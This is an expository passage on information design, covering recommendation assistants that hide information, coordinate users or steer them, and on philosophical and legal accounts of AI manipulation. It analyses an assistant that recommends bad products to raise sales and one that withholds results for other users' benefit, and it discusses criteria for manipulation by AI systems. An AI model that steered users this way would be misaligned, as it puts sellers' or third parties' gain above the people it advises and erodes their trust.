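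Robert Aumann introduced this kind of arrangement in 1974 under the name *correlated equilibrium*. Let ρ(a) be the probability that the assistant recommends the combination of actions a, in which player i's part is aᵢ and the other players' parts are a₋ᵢ. The arrangement is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player i, every recommendation aᵢ and every alternative b,

Σ ρ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

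where the sum runs over everything the assistant might have told the others. This is the obedience condition for a single user, with the other players' recommendations in place of the unknown state of the world. It assumes that the others do as the assistant says. The assistant in the crossing example knows nothing about the world that the drivers do not. Its only private information is what it told each of them.

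That information has to stay private in this example. If both drivers could see that the assistant had told both of them to stop, each would go. In other games, a public recommendation works just as well. *Position* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025) describes two companies that each choose either free-form language or structured messages for their negotiating agents. The first company gets 5 and the second 3 if both choose language, the payoffs are reversed if both choose structured messages, and each loses 2 if they choose differently. If a mediator tosses a coin and recommends the same format to both, each company gets 4 on average. Neither company would deviate even if it saw both recommendations, because deviating would only cause a mismatch.

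### Route advice

Suppose 900 drivers choose between a left road and a right road. An accident has slowed one of the roads, and each is equally likely to be the slow one. A trip takes 10 minutes on the clear road or 30 on the slow road, plus one minute for every 30 cars on that road. Only the assistant knows which road is slow.

| What the assistant does | Clear road | Slow road | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
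| Says nothing | 450 drivers, 25 min | 450 drivers, 45 min | 35 min |
| Names the clear road, and everyone takes it | 900 drivers, 40 min | empty, 30 min | 40 min |
| Names the clear road, and drivers allow for each other | 750 drivers, 35 min | 150 drivers, 35 min | 35 min |
| Privately sends 600 drivers to the clear road and 300 to the slow one | 600 drivers, 30 min | 300 drivers, 40 min | 33.3 min |

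If the assistant tells everyone which road is faster and they all take it, that road becomes the slower one. A driver who expects this is better off ignoring the advice. If drivers anticipate one another's choices, they spread out until both roads take 35 minutes, and on average they are no better off than if the assistant had said nothing.

Private recommendations do better because a driver choosing for herself ignores the delay she causes the drivers behind her. Compared with the third row, the assistant moves 150 drivers from the clear road to the slow one. Trips become 5 minutes shorter for the 600 drivers who stay on the clear road and 5 minutes longer for the 300 now on the slow one.

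The assistant picks the 600 at random, so a driver who hears "left" concludes that the left road is clear with probability 2/3. She expects a trip of 2/3 × 30 + 1/3 × 40 = 33.3 minutes if she obeys and 36.7 minutes if she takes the right road. She therefore obeys, even though she knows that the assistant deliberately sends a third of its users down the slower road. Drivers would follow the advice as long as the assistant sent between 450 and 750 of them to the clear road. Above 750, the road it most often recommends would be too crowded to be worth taking.

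More information would make these drivers worse off on average. If a radio station announced which road was clear, drivers the assistant had sent to the slow road would switch until both roads took 35 minutes again. The average trip would then be 1.7 minutes longer, even though the announcement was true.

This also makes the arrangement hard to maintain. A single driver who learned from another app which road was clear could always take it and finish in 30 minutes, so every driver has a reason to look for a second source. A commuter might also compare trips with a colleague who took the other road. The example assumes identical drivers who all use one app, and real savings would depend on how much actual drivers differ from that.

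Navigation services may not attempt anything this elaborate. Li, Courcoubetis and Duan (2018), in *Recommending Paths*, describe Waze and Google Maps as estimating the current travel cost of each route and suggesting the route with the lowest. They call such services *myopic*. They also point out a different problem, which is that even without congestion, a service that relies on its users' reports gets no information about a road it never recommends.

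### Getting someone to try the other option

*Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"*, a 2014 paper by Kremer, Mansour and Perry, studies this problem. Suppose users arrive one at a time and choose between two options. Option A pays 0.7 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. Option B pays 0 or 1 with equal probability. An option pays the same amount to every user who chooses it, but nobody knows that amount until someone has tried the option.

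A's average reward is 0.56 and B's is 0.5, so the first user tries A. If her result is public and her reward was 0.7, every later user also chooses A, because B's average is still only 0.5. Nobody ever tries B, although there is an even chance that its reward is 1.

If only the assistant sees the first result, it can do better. It sends the second user to B whenever A paid 0, and also in a share q of the cases where A paid 0.7. When it recommends B, she cannot tell which of the two has happened. Following the advice gains her 0.5 on average if A paid 0 and costs her 0.2 on average if A paid 0.7, so she obeys as long as

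0.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × q × 0.2 ≥ 0,

which means that q can be at most 0.625. The assistant can therefore send her to B in up to 62.5 percent of the cases where A is good. When it recommends A, she knows that A paid 0.7 and is happy to take it.

By the third user, the assistant may already know that B's reward is 1, which makes a recommendation of B more attractive. The assistant can therefore recommend B to her in all the remaining cases where nobody has tried it, and she still follows the recommendation. From the fourth user on, the assistant knows both rewards and recommends the better option.

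| User | Average payoff if results are public | Average payoff if the assistant hides them |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Second | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Third | 0.66 | 0.675 |
| Each later user | 0.66 | 0.78 |

The whole loss falls on the second user, who gets 0.1 less than if she could see the first result, and no more than if she had no assistant and chose A. Like the shopper whose assistant recommends as many bad products as she will tolerate, she gains nothing from the advice, but here the benefit goes to other users instead of a seller. The group as a whole is ahead by the fourth user, and the gain grows with each user after her. Whether withholding a result from the second user for other people's benefit counts as manipulation depends on the definition, which a later section discusses.

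Li and colleagues found a similar result for a road whose condition keeps changing. In their model, one driver travels in each period and takes either a safe road, which never changes, or a risky road, which switches at random between a good and a bad condition. The platform learns the risky road's condition only from drivers who have just used it. The best policy for drivers as a whole sometimes sends someone down the risky road when it looks worse than the safe one, because she may discover that it has improved.

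A myopic platform never does this. As a result, if costs in the next period count for a fraction β of the same costs now, the total cost under a myopic platform that uses drivers' reports can be up to 1/(1 − β) times the lowest possible cost, or ten times when β = 0.9. The worst case occurs when the risky road is almost certainly good and will stay good for a long time, but the safe road looks very slightly better, so nobody ever checks the risky one.

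If the platform follows the best policy but publishes all past reports, selfish drivers ignore its advice whenever the risky road looks worse, and the result is the same as with a myopic platform. Li and colleagues prove that if the platform hides the reports, following its recommendations is a correlated equilibrium, even when drivers know its algorithm and how often the road's condition changes.

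The proof starts from the fact that the platform could always send everyone down the safe road, so under its best policy drivers do at least as well, on average, as they would on that road. Those it sends down the safe road do exactly that well, so those it sends down the risky road must do at least that well on average. Some of them do worse because they are exploring, and others do better because of what earlier drivers found, but a driver cannot tell which group she is in. When the platform recommends the safe road, she has no reason to try the risky one, because a platform that values information gives up on the risky road later than a selfish driver would.

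This argument holds only if the platform has been running for a long time and the driver doesn't know what has happened recently. The second user in the previous example knew her place in the queue, so the assistant could send her to B only some of the time. A driver who sees an accident being cleared from the risky road also has information that the platform cannot hide.

The researchers also replaced the ideal policy with Q-learning, a standard method by which a program learns from trial and error, and gave it only the last few reports. Drivers would then have reason to refuse its advice in some versions of the two-road problem. The range of such cases shrank as the program used more reports and almost vanished with six or more. These results come from calculations with simulated roads and no real drivers. A service could also pay people to explore, but Li and colleagues note that many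 traffic services cannot do this.

### Users who fear that others will not follow

In a correlated equilibrium, each user does best to follow the advice if she expects the others to follow it. That expectation can fail when an action is worthwhile only if enough people take it. In a simple example from Farhadi and Chli (2026), *Robust Information Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Complementarities*, an assistant advises three people to cooperate. Each person who cooperates gives up 2 and gets 1, plus up to 1.5 more depending on how many of the others cooperate. If both of the others cooperate, each person gains 0.5 by cooperating, so the advice satisfies ordinary obedience. If neither does, she loses 1 by cooperating. Everyone cooperating and everyone refusing are therefore both equilibria.

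Farhadi and Chli assume that users end up in the equilibrium with the least cooperation, and look for advice that works even then. The assistant invites people one after another. An invitation satisfies *sequential obedience* if accepting it is the best choice for someone who expects only the people invited before her to accept. If the three people in the example always receive their invitations in the same order, the first person refuses, because she expects to cooperate alone and lose 1.

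Their main example concerns vaccination, again with three people. The benefit of vaccination is equally likely to be high or low, and only the public-health authority knows which. The table shows what a person gains or loses by getting vaccinated.

| Others vaccinated | High benefit | Low benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.65 | −0.95 |
| 2 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Average | 0.65 | −0.95 |

The authority values full vaccination at 12 when the benefit is high and 6 when it is low. If it checks only that each person would comply when the others do, it would advise everyone to get vaccinated in both cases and expect an average of 9. A person who trusts the others to comply is barely willing to comply herself, since she gains 0.9 half the time and loses 0.9 the other half. But someone who expects nobody else to comply would lose 0.3 on average by getting vaccinated. Cautious people therefore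 all refuse, and the authority gets 0.

The policy that satisfies sequential obedience invites everyone when the benefit is high. When it is low, the policy invites everyone with some probability p and otherwise invites nobody. The order of the invitations is random and people do not know their place in it, so each person is equally likely to have zero, one or two people ahead of her. She accepts if

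0.5 × 0.65 − 0.5 × p × 0.95 ≥ 0,

so p can be as high as 0.684. The authority then achieves an average of 8.05, which is less than the 9 it hoped for but much better than 0.

The cautious users also benefit from their caution. When everyone follows the first policy, each person gains nothing on average compared with nobody being vaccinated. Under the second policy, each gains about 0.14, because the authority has to invite people less often when vaccination is bad for them individually.

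The second policy fails if the authority announces it publicly. Everyone who heard "get vaccinated" would put the probability that the benefit was high at about 0.6. Someone who also expected nobody else to comply would lose about 0.17 on average by getting vaccinated, so everyone refusing would again be an equilibrium. Even if the invitations were private, the same fear would lead someone to refuse if she knew she was first in line or believed that those ahead of her had refused. The policy therefore works even if people doubt that those after them will comply, but they must still trust that those before them did.

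In this class of problems, Farhadi and Chli prove that the best robust policy invites either everyone or nobody in each state, if the value of cooperation to the designer grows at least in proportion to the number who cooperate. They also simulated ten firms deciding whether to adopt a technology that becomes more useful as the market matures. With an adoption cost of 2, a policy that met only ordinary obedience recommended adoption once market readiness passed 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, but cautious firms never adopted. The robust policy recommended adoption only once readiness reached about 0.56, and cautious firms followed it.

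When an assistant advises the same people repeatedly, whether they follow today's advice may depend on what it will recommend tomorrow, and someone who has ignored it once still has to decide what to do next. Sun and Nayyar (2026), in *Action Recommendations for Sequentially Rational Strategic Agents*, require every recommendation to be worth following whatever has happened before, including earlier disobedience. In their model, the assistant has two users and all three see the same facts about the situation, so its only advantage is that it can coordinate what it tells them.

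The method starts from the last step. For each situation that could arise there, it finds the recommendations that are best for the assistant's designer among those that both users would follow. It then adds what each user can expect from the last step to the payoffs of the step before, and repeats the calculation. Each calculation is a *linear program*, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. An assistant designed this way never relies on promises or threats of later advice that its users would then have reason to ignore.

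### How AI agents respond to mediators

Some conflicts are too severe for advice to resolve. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, so no recommendation to cooperate can satisfy obedience.

A mediator that can act for the players has more options. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate their decisions to it, and defects for a player who delegates alone. If the other player delegates, a player gets 2 by delegating and 1 by defecting. If the other player does not delegate, both choices give the same payoff. A player who knows the mediator's policy therefore never does worse by delegating.

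In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested such mediators with six language models in the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points. The models proposed mediators and voted on them, then decided whether to delegate to the winner after seeing its full plan. Their average payoff was 0.07 without a mediator and 0.70 with one, on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

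With a mediator, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two configurations of Gemini 3 Flash scored between 0.76 and 0.87, while Qwen3-30B scored 0.58 and the older GPT-4o scored 0.24. The last two often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. Tewolde and colleagues describe cases in which GPT-4o identified delegating as the best choice but still picked at random to "stay unpredictable". When they simulated a population that gradually shifted towards the more successful models, the population reached full cooperation.

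These models handed a decision over to the mediator rather than following a private recommendation they were free to ignore. They also helped design the mediator, so the experiment provides little evidence of how they would treat one that someone else had built, perhaps to serve the builder's own purposes.

Mediation also did best among five interventions in *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models on 1,535 scenarios such as arms races and medical malpractice. In 39 percent of cases without any intervention, the models failed to choose the action that was best for everyone. The failure rate was 23 percent in scenarios modelled on chicken and 53 percent in those modelled on the prisoner's dilemma. The paper reports that interventions helped by up to 31 percent, but it describes this as an improvement in good outcomes in one place and a reduction in failures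 in another, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

Neither people nor models can be expected to satisfy an obedience condition exactly. Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, allow for this by letting each player lose up to a fixed amount by following a recommendation. Their theory predicts the most random pattern of play that meets this looser condition. They fitted it to existing data on people playing twelve games and to 201,600 decisions by six deployments of OpenAI's GPT-5 family. It matched the human data better than a standard theory in which players choose independently and make fewer of the mistakes that would lower their payoffs most. The standard theory did better on pairings of humans and AIs that the researchers constructed to be independent.

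Zhao and colleagues allow a separate margin of error for each player and action, and this flexibility alone would help their theory fit the data. Their players also chose without a mediator's advice, so the fitted margins describe how far play departs from the best response. A designer who used them to predict how often people or models would follow a recommendation would have to assume that the same margins apply when players receive advice.

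## What users tell the assistant when they know how it will respond

Knowing an assistant's policy affects what users tell it as well as how they interpret its advice. A shopper who expects her assistant to recommend the most expensive product she can afford has a reason to understate her budget. A user who knows that an assistant tends to agree with stated opinions may hide her own to get a franker answer.

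### Honesty and obedience

In 1982 the economist Roger Myerson worked out what a policy must satisfy when people both report private information and decide whether to follow the advice they get. Being honest and then following the advice must be at least as good for the user as any other combination of a report and a later action, including lying and then disobeying.

Let t stand for what the user privately knows about herself, and let σ(a | r, ω) be the probability that the assistant recommends action a when she reports r and the state of the world is ω. Let δ be a plan for responding to advice, so that δ(a) is what she does when she hears a. If her private information tells her nothing about ω, the requirement is that for every t, every report r and every plan δ,

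Σ μ(ω)σ(a | t, ω)u(a, ω, t) ≥ Σ μ(ω)σ(a | r, ω)u(δ(a), ω, t),

where both sums run over all states and recommendations. Setting r = t gives the obedience condition from earlier. Setting δ(a) = a gives honesty for a user who always does as she is told. A policy can pass both of these tests and still fail the full requirement.

Suppose house prices are about to either rise, with probability 0.6, or fall, and an assistant knows which. Each user wants either to buy a house or to sell one, and the assistant tells her to "act now" or "wait". A buyer who acts gains 1 if prices rise and loses 1 if they fall. The payoffs are reversed for a seller, and waiting is worth zero to both. The assistant earns a fee on purchases, so it tells every buyer to act now. It advises sellers honestly, telling them to act only when prices are about to fall.

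| What a buyer does | Her average gain |
|---|---|
| Says she is buying and follows the advice | 0.2 |
| Says she is buying and ignores the advice | 0 |
| Says she is selling and follows the advice | −0.4 |
| Says she is selling and does the opposite | 0.6 |

A buyer can't gain by only lying to the assistant or only ignoring its advice, but can gain by doing both. If the buyer claims to be selling and the assistant advises waiting, the buyer can infer that prices are about to rise and buy before they do.

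Making the advice to sellers a little vaguer doesn't solve the problem. Buyers and sellers want opposite things, so a buyer who poses as a seller and does the opposite of what the assistant advises gains as much from the advice as a seller would, on top of her 0.2. The assistant can tell all buyers to buy and still keep them honest only if its advice to sellers is worthless. It could instead advise buyers honestly too, or ask sellers to prove that they own a house.

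### Assistants that remember

*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends the requirement to lasting relationships. In Tian's model, an AI agent reports to the person who controls it, but Tian notes that the framework also fits other relationships with similar features. A user who confides in an assistant with memory is in much the same position as that agent. Each time, she reports something, hears a recommendation, may learn a little more, and acts. The outcome becomes part of the record that determines how the assistant treats her later.

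Honesty and obedience now have to be the user's best plan for the rest of the relationship, whatever has happened so far. A user who has lied can then choose whatever action suits her, so the designer has to compare honesty with each lie followed by her best action after it. Tian shows that, under some technical conditions, the designer can check this one date at a time. Each check covers honesty, obedience and whether the user later gets the treatment she was promised earlier.

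An assistant's memory can make a user less honest even when she is satisfied with today's advice. Suppose she wants golf clubs as a present for a friend, and her assistant records everything she asks about as her own interest. Asking openly improves today's advice by 3 but makes each of her next ten consultations worse by 0.5, because the assistant keeps suggesting golf equipment. She would ask if the assistant forgot the conversation, but because it remembers, she would lose 5 to gain 3, so she looks for the clubs somewhere else.

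The assistant would serve her better if it could promise to disregard presents. Tian similarly finds that better monitoring never hurts a designer who can commit to ignoring part of what it reveals. Without that commitment, revealing everything can be worse than revealing some of it, because people behave differently when everything is revealed. The result requires a commitment that covers the whole relationship, so a user whose assistant promises to forget something has to trust that a later version will keep the promise.

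### An experiment with a music player

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people change their behaviour to influence later recommendations. They built a music player, recruited 750 people to use it, and analysed data from 657 after excluding those with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme behaviour. Participants listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The player picked every song at random, whatever they did.

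At the start, half of the participants learned that they would get personalised recommendations at the end, and the other half learned that the researchers wanted to know what music the general population likes. In the first session, everyone used the music player as they would use Spotify or Pandora. Before the second session, some participants read that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, others read that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song, and the rest read nothing new about it.

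In the second session, participants who had read about likes used the like and dislike buttons on an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for those who had read about listening time. The ratio is 1.8, although it is given as 1.9 in the paper's abstract. Participants who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who did not, and skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds. These participants seem to have given up some listening to tell the algorithm more about their tastes.

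Participants might have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that the promise of recommendations changed every behaviour they measured, even though it revealed nothing about how the algorithm worked and each participant saw only one version of it. They also note that people who read about listening time gave 3.0 fewer likes and dislikes than people who read nothing new, as though they had concluded that the buttons no longer mattered much. This is probably the best evidence against the objection, because the instructions had not suggested using the buttons less.

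Their other evidence is weaker. They report that participants who read about likes also varied their listening times less, but this change was not significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. They also argue that a wish to please would not make younger participants skip more and older ones click more, but only the difference in skipping was statistically significant.

The researchers found no strong evidence that a description of the algorithm mattered more to participants who were about to receive recommendations from it. This doesn't fit a purely strategic explanation very well, because those participants had more reason to respond to it. The researchers suggest that participants brought habits from other platforms, where they had learned to treat likes as the best way to influence an algorithm.

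The researchers also asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithms or hide things from them. About 47 percent described clearly strategic behaviour, 28 percent did not, and the other answers were unclear. One participant reported giving a thumbs-up to a song they hated in the hope of hearing similar bands, and another reported leaving videos playing in an empty room to stay unpredictable. The 47 percent is a rough figure because ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions, and its results had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across sessions. The question also gave examples of strategic behaviour, which may have prompted some answers.

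### When strategic behaviour helps the platform, and when it misleads it

The experiment grew out of a theoretical model in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023). In the model, a platform announces its algorithm, then uses a person's clicks to infer which kind of user she is from a list of possible kinds. A naive user does whatever benefits her most at the moment, while a strategic user considers what the platform will eventually conclude about her and chooses the behaviour that serves her best in the long run.

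In the main example, a film service sorts users into three types: those who watch only horror, those who watch only comedies, and those who watch anything. Suppose a user enjoys 80 percent of horror films and 60 percent of comedies. If she clicks on everything she enjoys, the service classifies her as someone who watches anything and shows her equal numbers of each, so she enjoys 70 percent of what she sees. If she ignores all comedies, the service classifies her as a horror fan and shows her horror 99 percent of the time, and she enjoys and clicks on about 79 percent of what she sees. The service also gains, because it earns money from clicks.

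Cen and colleagues prove that a user's strategic behaviour never hurts the platform when the two have the same payoff and the platform's algorithm stays fixed. More broadly, they show that it helps when the two payoffs are close enough. The user is then cooperating, in a sense, because she uses her clicks to show the platform what she wants to see when its categories are too crude to describe her tastes.

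The platform's data can mislead it when it wants to change its algorithm. This user has never clicked on comedies, so the platform predicts that she would click on nothing if it dropped horror films. In fact, she would click on 60 percent of the comedies. The records are accurate, but they describe how she behaves under the current algorithm. Cen and colleagues construct a case in which a platform predicts that showing less toxic content would reduce clicks, when it would actually increase them. They also show that a tiny change to an algorithm can make the platform's prediction about as wrong as it could be, even when its list of possible users is detailed enough to describe almost any behaviour.

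A more detailed list can leave the service worse off. Suppose the service adds a category that matches the user's strategic clicks more closely but comes with films she likes less. Pretending to be a horror fan then no longer works, and her next-best strategy may earn the service less than before.

A platform can get round strategic users by measuring something they don't think to control, such as how long they pause over a post, but only until they find out. Cen and colleagues recommend making strategic behaviour unnecessary instead. They call an algorithm *trustworthy* if it gives users no reason to behave strategically and guarantees them some minimum average payoff. They suggest offering a choice of algorithms and better ways to give feedback. The film service, for example, could let the user ask for mostly horror. They assume in their model that users know the algorithm perfectly, which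 is rarely true, but they expect the problems to be worse when users are mistaken about it.

### How far ahead a user has to plan

To influence an algorithm, users often have to give something up now for better recommendations later. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how much foresight this takes when the algorithm tries to hold people's attention for as long as possible. In the model, a user deliberately decides whether to start watching something, but impulse determines how long she continues. Some content holds her attention longer than content she values more. Similarly, a therapy chatbot's affirming replies could prolong conversations and delay progress.

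Suppose tempting content is worth 9 to her and the content she would rather see is worth 10. If she always accepts what the algorithm offers, she gets 9 each time. If she refuses the tempting content once, she gets nothing now and 10 each time afterwards. With a discount factor of γ, meaning that she values a reward at the next step at γ times the same reward now, refusing is worthwhile if

10γ/(1 − γ) > 9/(1 − γ),

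or γ > 0.9. This corresponds to a planning horizon, defined as 1/(1 − γ), of more than ten steps. In general the horizon has to exceed r_b/(r_b − r_a), where r_a is the value of the tempting content and r_b the value of the better content. The closer the two are in value, the further ahead she has to plan. If she doesn't look far enough ahead, she keeps watching the tempting content and the algorithm keeps offering it.

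This is easier when the user can tell the algorithm what she wants separately from choosing what to watch, through a small effort that the algorithm can observe. Suppose the platform adds a "not interested" button, pressing it takes effort that lowers her payoff by 0.5, and the tempting content holds her attention twice as long as the better content. She can now press the button and still watch the tempting content just under half of the time, which is little enough that the algorithm gains more by showing her the better content. Her immediate payoff is then about 0.5 × 9 − 0.5 = 4 instead of zero, and the horizon she needs falls from ten steps to six.

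These thresholds apply to users whose tastes are too rare to change what the algorithm shows by default. The model assumes that users know how much they value each kind of content and that the algorithm has already learned how each type of user behaves. The horizons are theoretical, and Shirali did not measure how far ahead real users plan.

### Users acting together

When a system infers one person's tastes from other people's behaviour, users with unusual tastes can also benefit when others change what they interact with. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) studies campaigns in which people deliberately interact with content they believe an algorithm suppresses. In its survey of 100 users of recommendation platforms, 32 said they had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what other people saw.

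A simplified version of their model shows how a campaign can work. Suppose 90 readers like ten popular books and another ten readers like ten niche books. The system looks for patterns in the ratings. The strength of a pattern, or its singular value, is here the square root of the product of the number of readers and the number of books, so it is 30 for the majority and 10 for the minority. If the system only picks up patterns stronger than 15, it learns nothing about the minority's tastes and recommends popular books to them.

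Now suppose 40 of the majority also rate the niche books, at 90 percent of the rating they give their favourites. The strength of the weaker pattern rises to about 15.2, so the system detects it and recommends to everyone the books they like best. But if these 40 users rated the niche books above their own favourites, the system would recommend niche books to them as well.

Honest ratings are therefore not an equilibrium if the majority cares even slightly about the minority and can organise. The platform can also benefit from organised rating campaigns. If it values accuracy, it gains because the minority gets better recommendations, and if it values engagement, it gains because people interact with more content. Fedorova and colleagues point out that users often see such campaigns as protests against the platform that benefits from them.

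### Feedback that trains a language model

Developers often train language models on people's judgments about which of two answers is better. Shirali notes that this training often uses the Bradley–Terry model and relies on people's responses matching their true interests. The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a score s and assumes that answer A beats answer B with probability

e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B)).

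If people compare every pair of answers equally often, an answer with more wins gets a higher score. This gives some people a reason to lie. Suppose five people compare answers A, B and C. Three of them prefer B to A, the other two prefer A to B, and everyone likes C least. The two who prefer A can make it score highest by falsely reporting that C is better than B.

| Answer | Wins if everyone is honest | Wins if two people lie |
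|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 |
| B | 8 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 2 |

Their lie gives A the highest score, so a model trained to give the highest-scoring answer will now give A. No single comparison looks suspicious, because an honest person might also have preferred C to B.

A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if at least three options can win and people may rank them in any order, the only strategyproof rule that doesn't involve chance is to let one person decide. Chance allows fairer rules, such as following one person picked at random, but they make worse choices. In the example, this rule would choose A 40 percent of the time even though most people prefer B.

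Better rules exist when the options lie on a single scale and each person prefers whatever is closest to their ideal. Suppose a developer asks five users how long answers should be, and their ideal lengths are 100, 200, 300, 400 and 900 words. If the developer uses the average, anyone whose ideal differs from it can gain by exaggerating. Nobody can gain by misstating their ideal if the developer uses the median, because a user who wants longer answers than the median cannot raise it by asking for even more, and asking for less can only lower it.

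Dissatisfaction in the table is the squared distance between the chosen length and each user's ideal, summed over the five users. The strategic rows show the equilibrium in which each user knows what the others will report.

| Rule | Length chosen | Dissatisfaction (honest average = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Average, honest reports | 380 words | 1.00 |
| Average, strategic reports of up to 1,000 words | 400 words | 1.01 |
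| Average, strategic reports of up to 5,000 words | 900 words | 4.48 |
| Median | 300 words | 1.08 |

Using the median of users' requests leaves them 8 percent more dissatisfied than averaging honest requests would. With a limit of 1,000 words, the median is also worse than averaging exaggerated requests, because the exaggerations largely cancel out. With a limit of 5,000, however, averaging lets the user who wants 900 words get exactly that by asking for 4,500. The median protects the other users from this exaggeration, but it leaves them less satisfied even when everyone would have been honest under averaging. Real feedback is harder to handle because it concerns many qualities of an answer at once, and people may not have a single ideal for each.

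One person among a million has almost no influence on a model that everyone shares, so she has little reason to lie in her feedback. The incentive to lie is much stronger when an assistant adapts to her personally or when many people coordinate. Fedorova and colleagues tested coordination by training a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on user records from the book website Goodreads so that it would recommend books. They then trained further versions on altered records, in which 80 percent of the users who mainly read the 30 most popular books had added books by ten niche authors.

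The altered records significantly improved recommendations for the readers who wanted those authors, and the model's overall accuracy hardly changed. But the campaign was simulated, and few real campaigns could recruit 80 percent of mainstream readers. Because overall accuracy stayed stable, a developer who watched only that figure might not notice a campaign, including one by bots promoting books that nobody wanted.

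## When influence on an informed user is manipulation

A shopper knows that her sales-maximising assistant recommends 3/7 of the bad products. The assistant doesn't deceive her, and she does as well by following its advice as by ignoring it, yet it sells her twice as much as an honest assistant would. Whether this is manipulation depends on the definition, which philosophers dispute.

### Accounts of manipulation

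The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) surveys the main accounts of manipulation. In an influential one, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence, which works in ways people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. If they are right, an assistant cannot manipulate a user through a policy she fully understands.

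The main objection to the view that manipulation must be hidden is that people often manipulate each other openly, through guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure. A teenager who nags for a new phone doesn't hide the tactic or the aim. A defender of the view can reply that someone who recognises a guilt trip and gives in was either coerced, if she could not resist, or moved by a bad reason. But this reply implies that a guilt trip the person recognises isn't manipulation, although most people would call it that.

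Other philosophers say that manipulation bypasses or subverts a person's reason. It rarely bypasses reason altogether, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. More often it subverts reason, as when a doctor who wants a patient to refuse a treatment says that 10 percent of patients die rather than that 90 percent survive. Knowing an assistant's policy may not protect a user from this, because she could know that it chooses its wording for effect and still react to the wording.

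Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues that manipulation need not damage anyone's reasoning. In one example, a man plans to tell you an outrageous lie. He spends two months winning your trust with sensible advice, sound arguments and claims you can easily check, but has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. He gave you only good reasons, and you reasoned well about them. If you later found his journal and learned of the plan, you would still conclude that he had been manipulating you.

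In another example, a presidential candidate cares only about global warming. She campaigns for popular policies on other issues, argues for them well and wins. She then pursues climate policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin's explanation is that manipulators choose reasons for their effect, and a good reason is sometimes the most effective one.

But both manipulators hide their plans, and would lose much of their influence if people knew about those plans. The examples are strong evidence against the view that manipulation must subvert reason, but they don't show that manipulation can happen in the open. The case of the informed shopper's assistant is a better test of that.

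More recent accounts disagree about her case. Robert Noggle (2025) argues that manipulation works by inducing a mistake, which can be a faulty belief, a faulty emotion, or acting against one's better judgment. The informed shopper makes no such mistake. Michael Klenk holds that manipulators influence people without caring whether their method reveals reasons to those people. The sales assistant fits this description at least in its behavior, since it reveals a product's quality only as far as this helps sales. Shlomo Cohen (2025) doubts that any set of necessary and sufficient conditions can define manipulation, and treats it as a matter of degree.

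### Criteria for AI systems

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses four possible criteria for manipulation that could apply to a system whose designers never meant it to manipulate anyone.

| Criterion | Meaning | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Influencing people raises the system's reward in training | A system may not act on the incentive |
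| Intent | The system behaves as though it were planning how its influence will serve an objective | Nobody agrees on how to measure this |
| Covertness | The person does not know how the system is trying to change her | It is unclear how much she has to know |
| Harm | The influence leaves her worse off | People disagree about what is harmful, and compared with what |

An incentive exists when a system can raise its reward by changing a person's beliefs, preferences or behaviour. For example, a video service rewarded for engagement could gain by drawing people into a long series that they keep watching only because they have already spent hours on it. Planning over a longer period gives a system more such opportunities. But a system may never discover the behaviour that would raise its reward, and an untrained one could behave manipulatively by chance. Carroll and colleagues use the term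 "intent" for systems that reliably act on their incentives. They stress that the word implies nothing about consciousness and does not excuse the designers.

A definition of manipulation that ignores intent would include accidental influence, but one that covers all intentional influence would also include a program that orders mathematics exercises so that students learn more.

The sales assistant's harm is difficult to judge because it depends on the baseline. An informed buyer gains nothing on average from its advice, so she is no worse off than with no assistant, but she is 0.3c worse off than with an honest one, where c is the product's price. The assistant clearly has an incentive to influence her and behaves as though it intended to, but its influence isn't covert.

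### The law and developers' promises

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

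The informed shopper's assistant would probably pass this test. It doesn't impair her ability to decide, and one disappointing purchase is rarely a significant harm. A naive user who loses money on a large investment would have a much stronger case.

*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) interprets "purposefully" in the draft law as requiring intent. This raises the question of whose intent counts when a system learned the behaviour by itself. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests inferring intent from the designers' or user's intentions, the product's purpose, or foreseeable effects.

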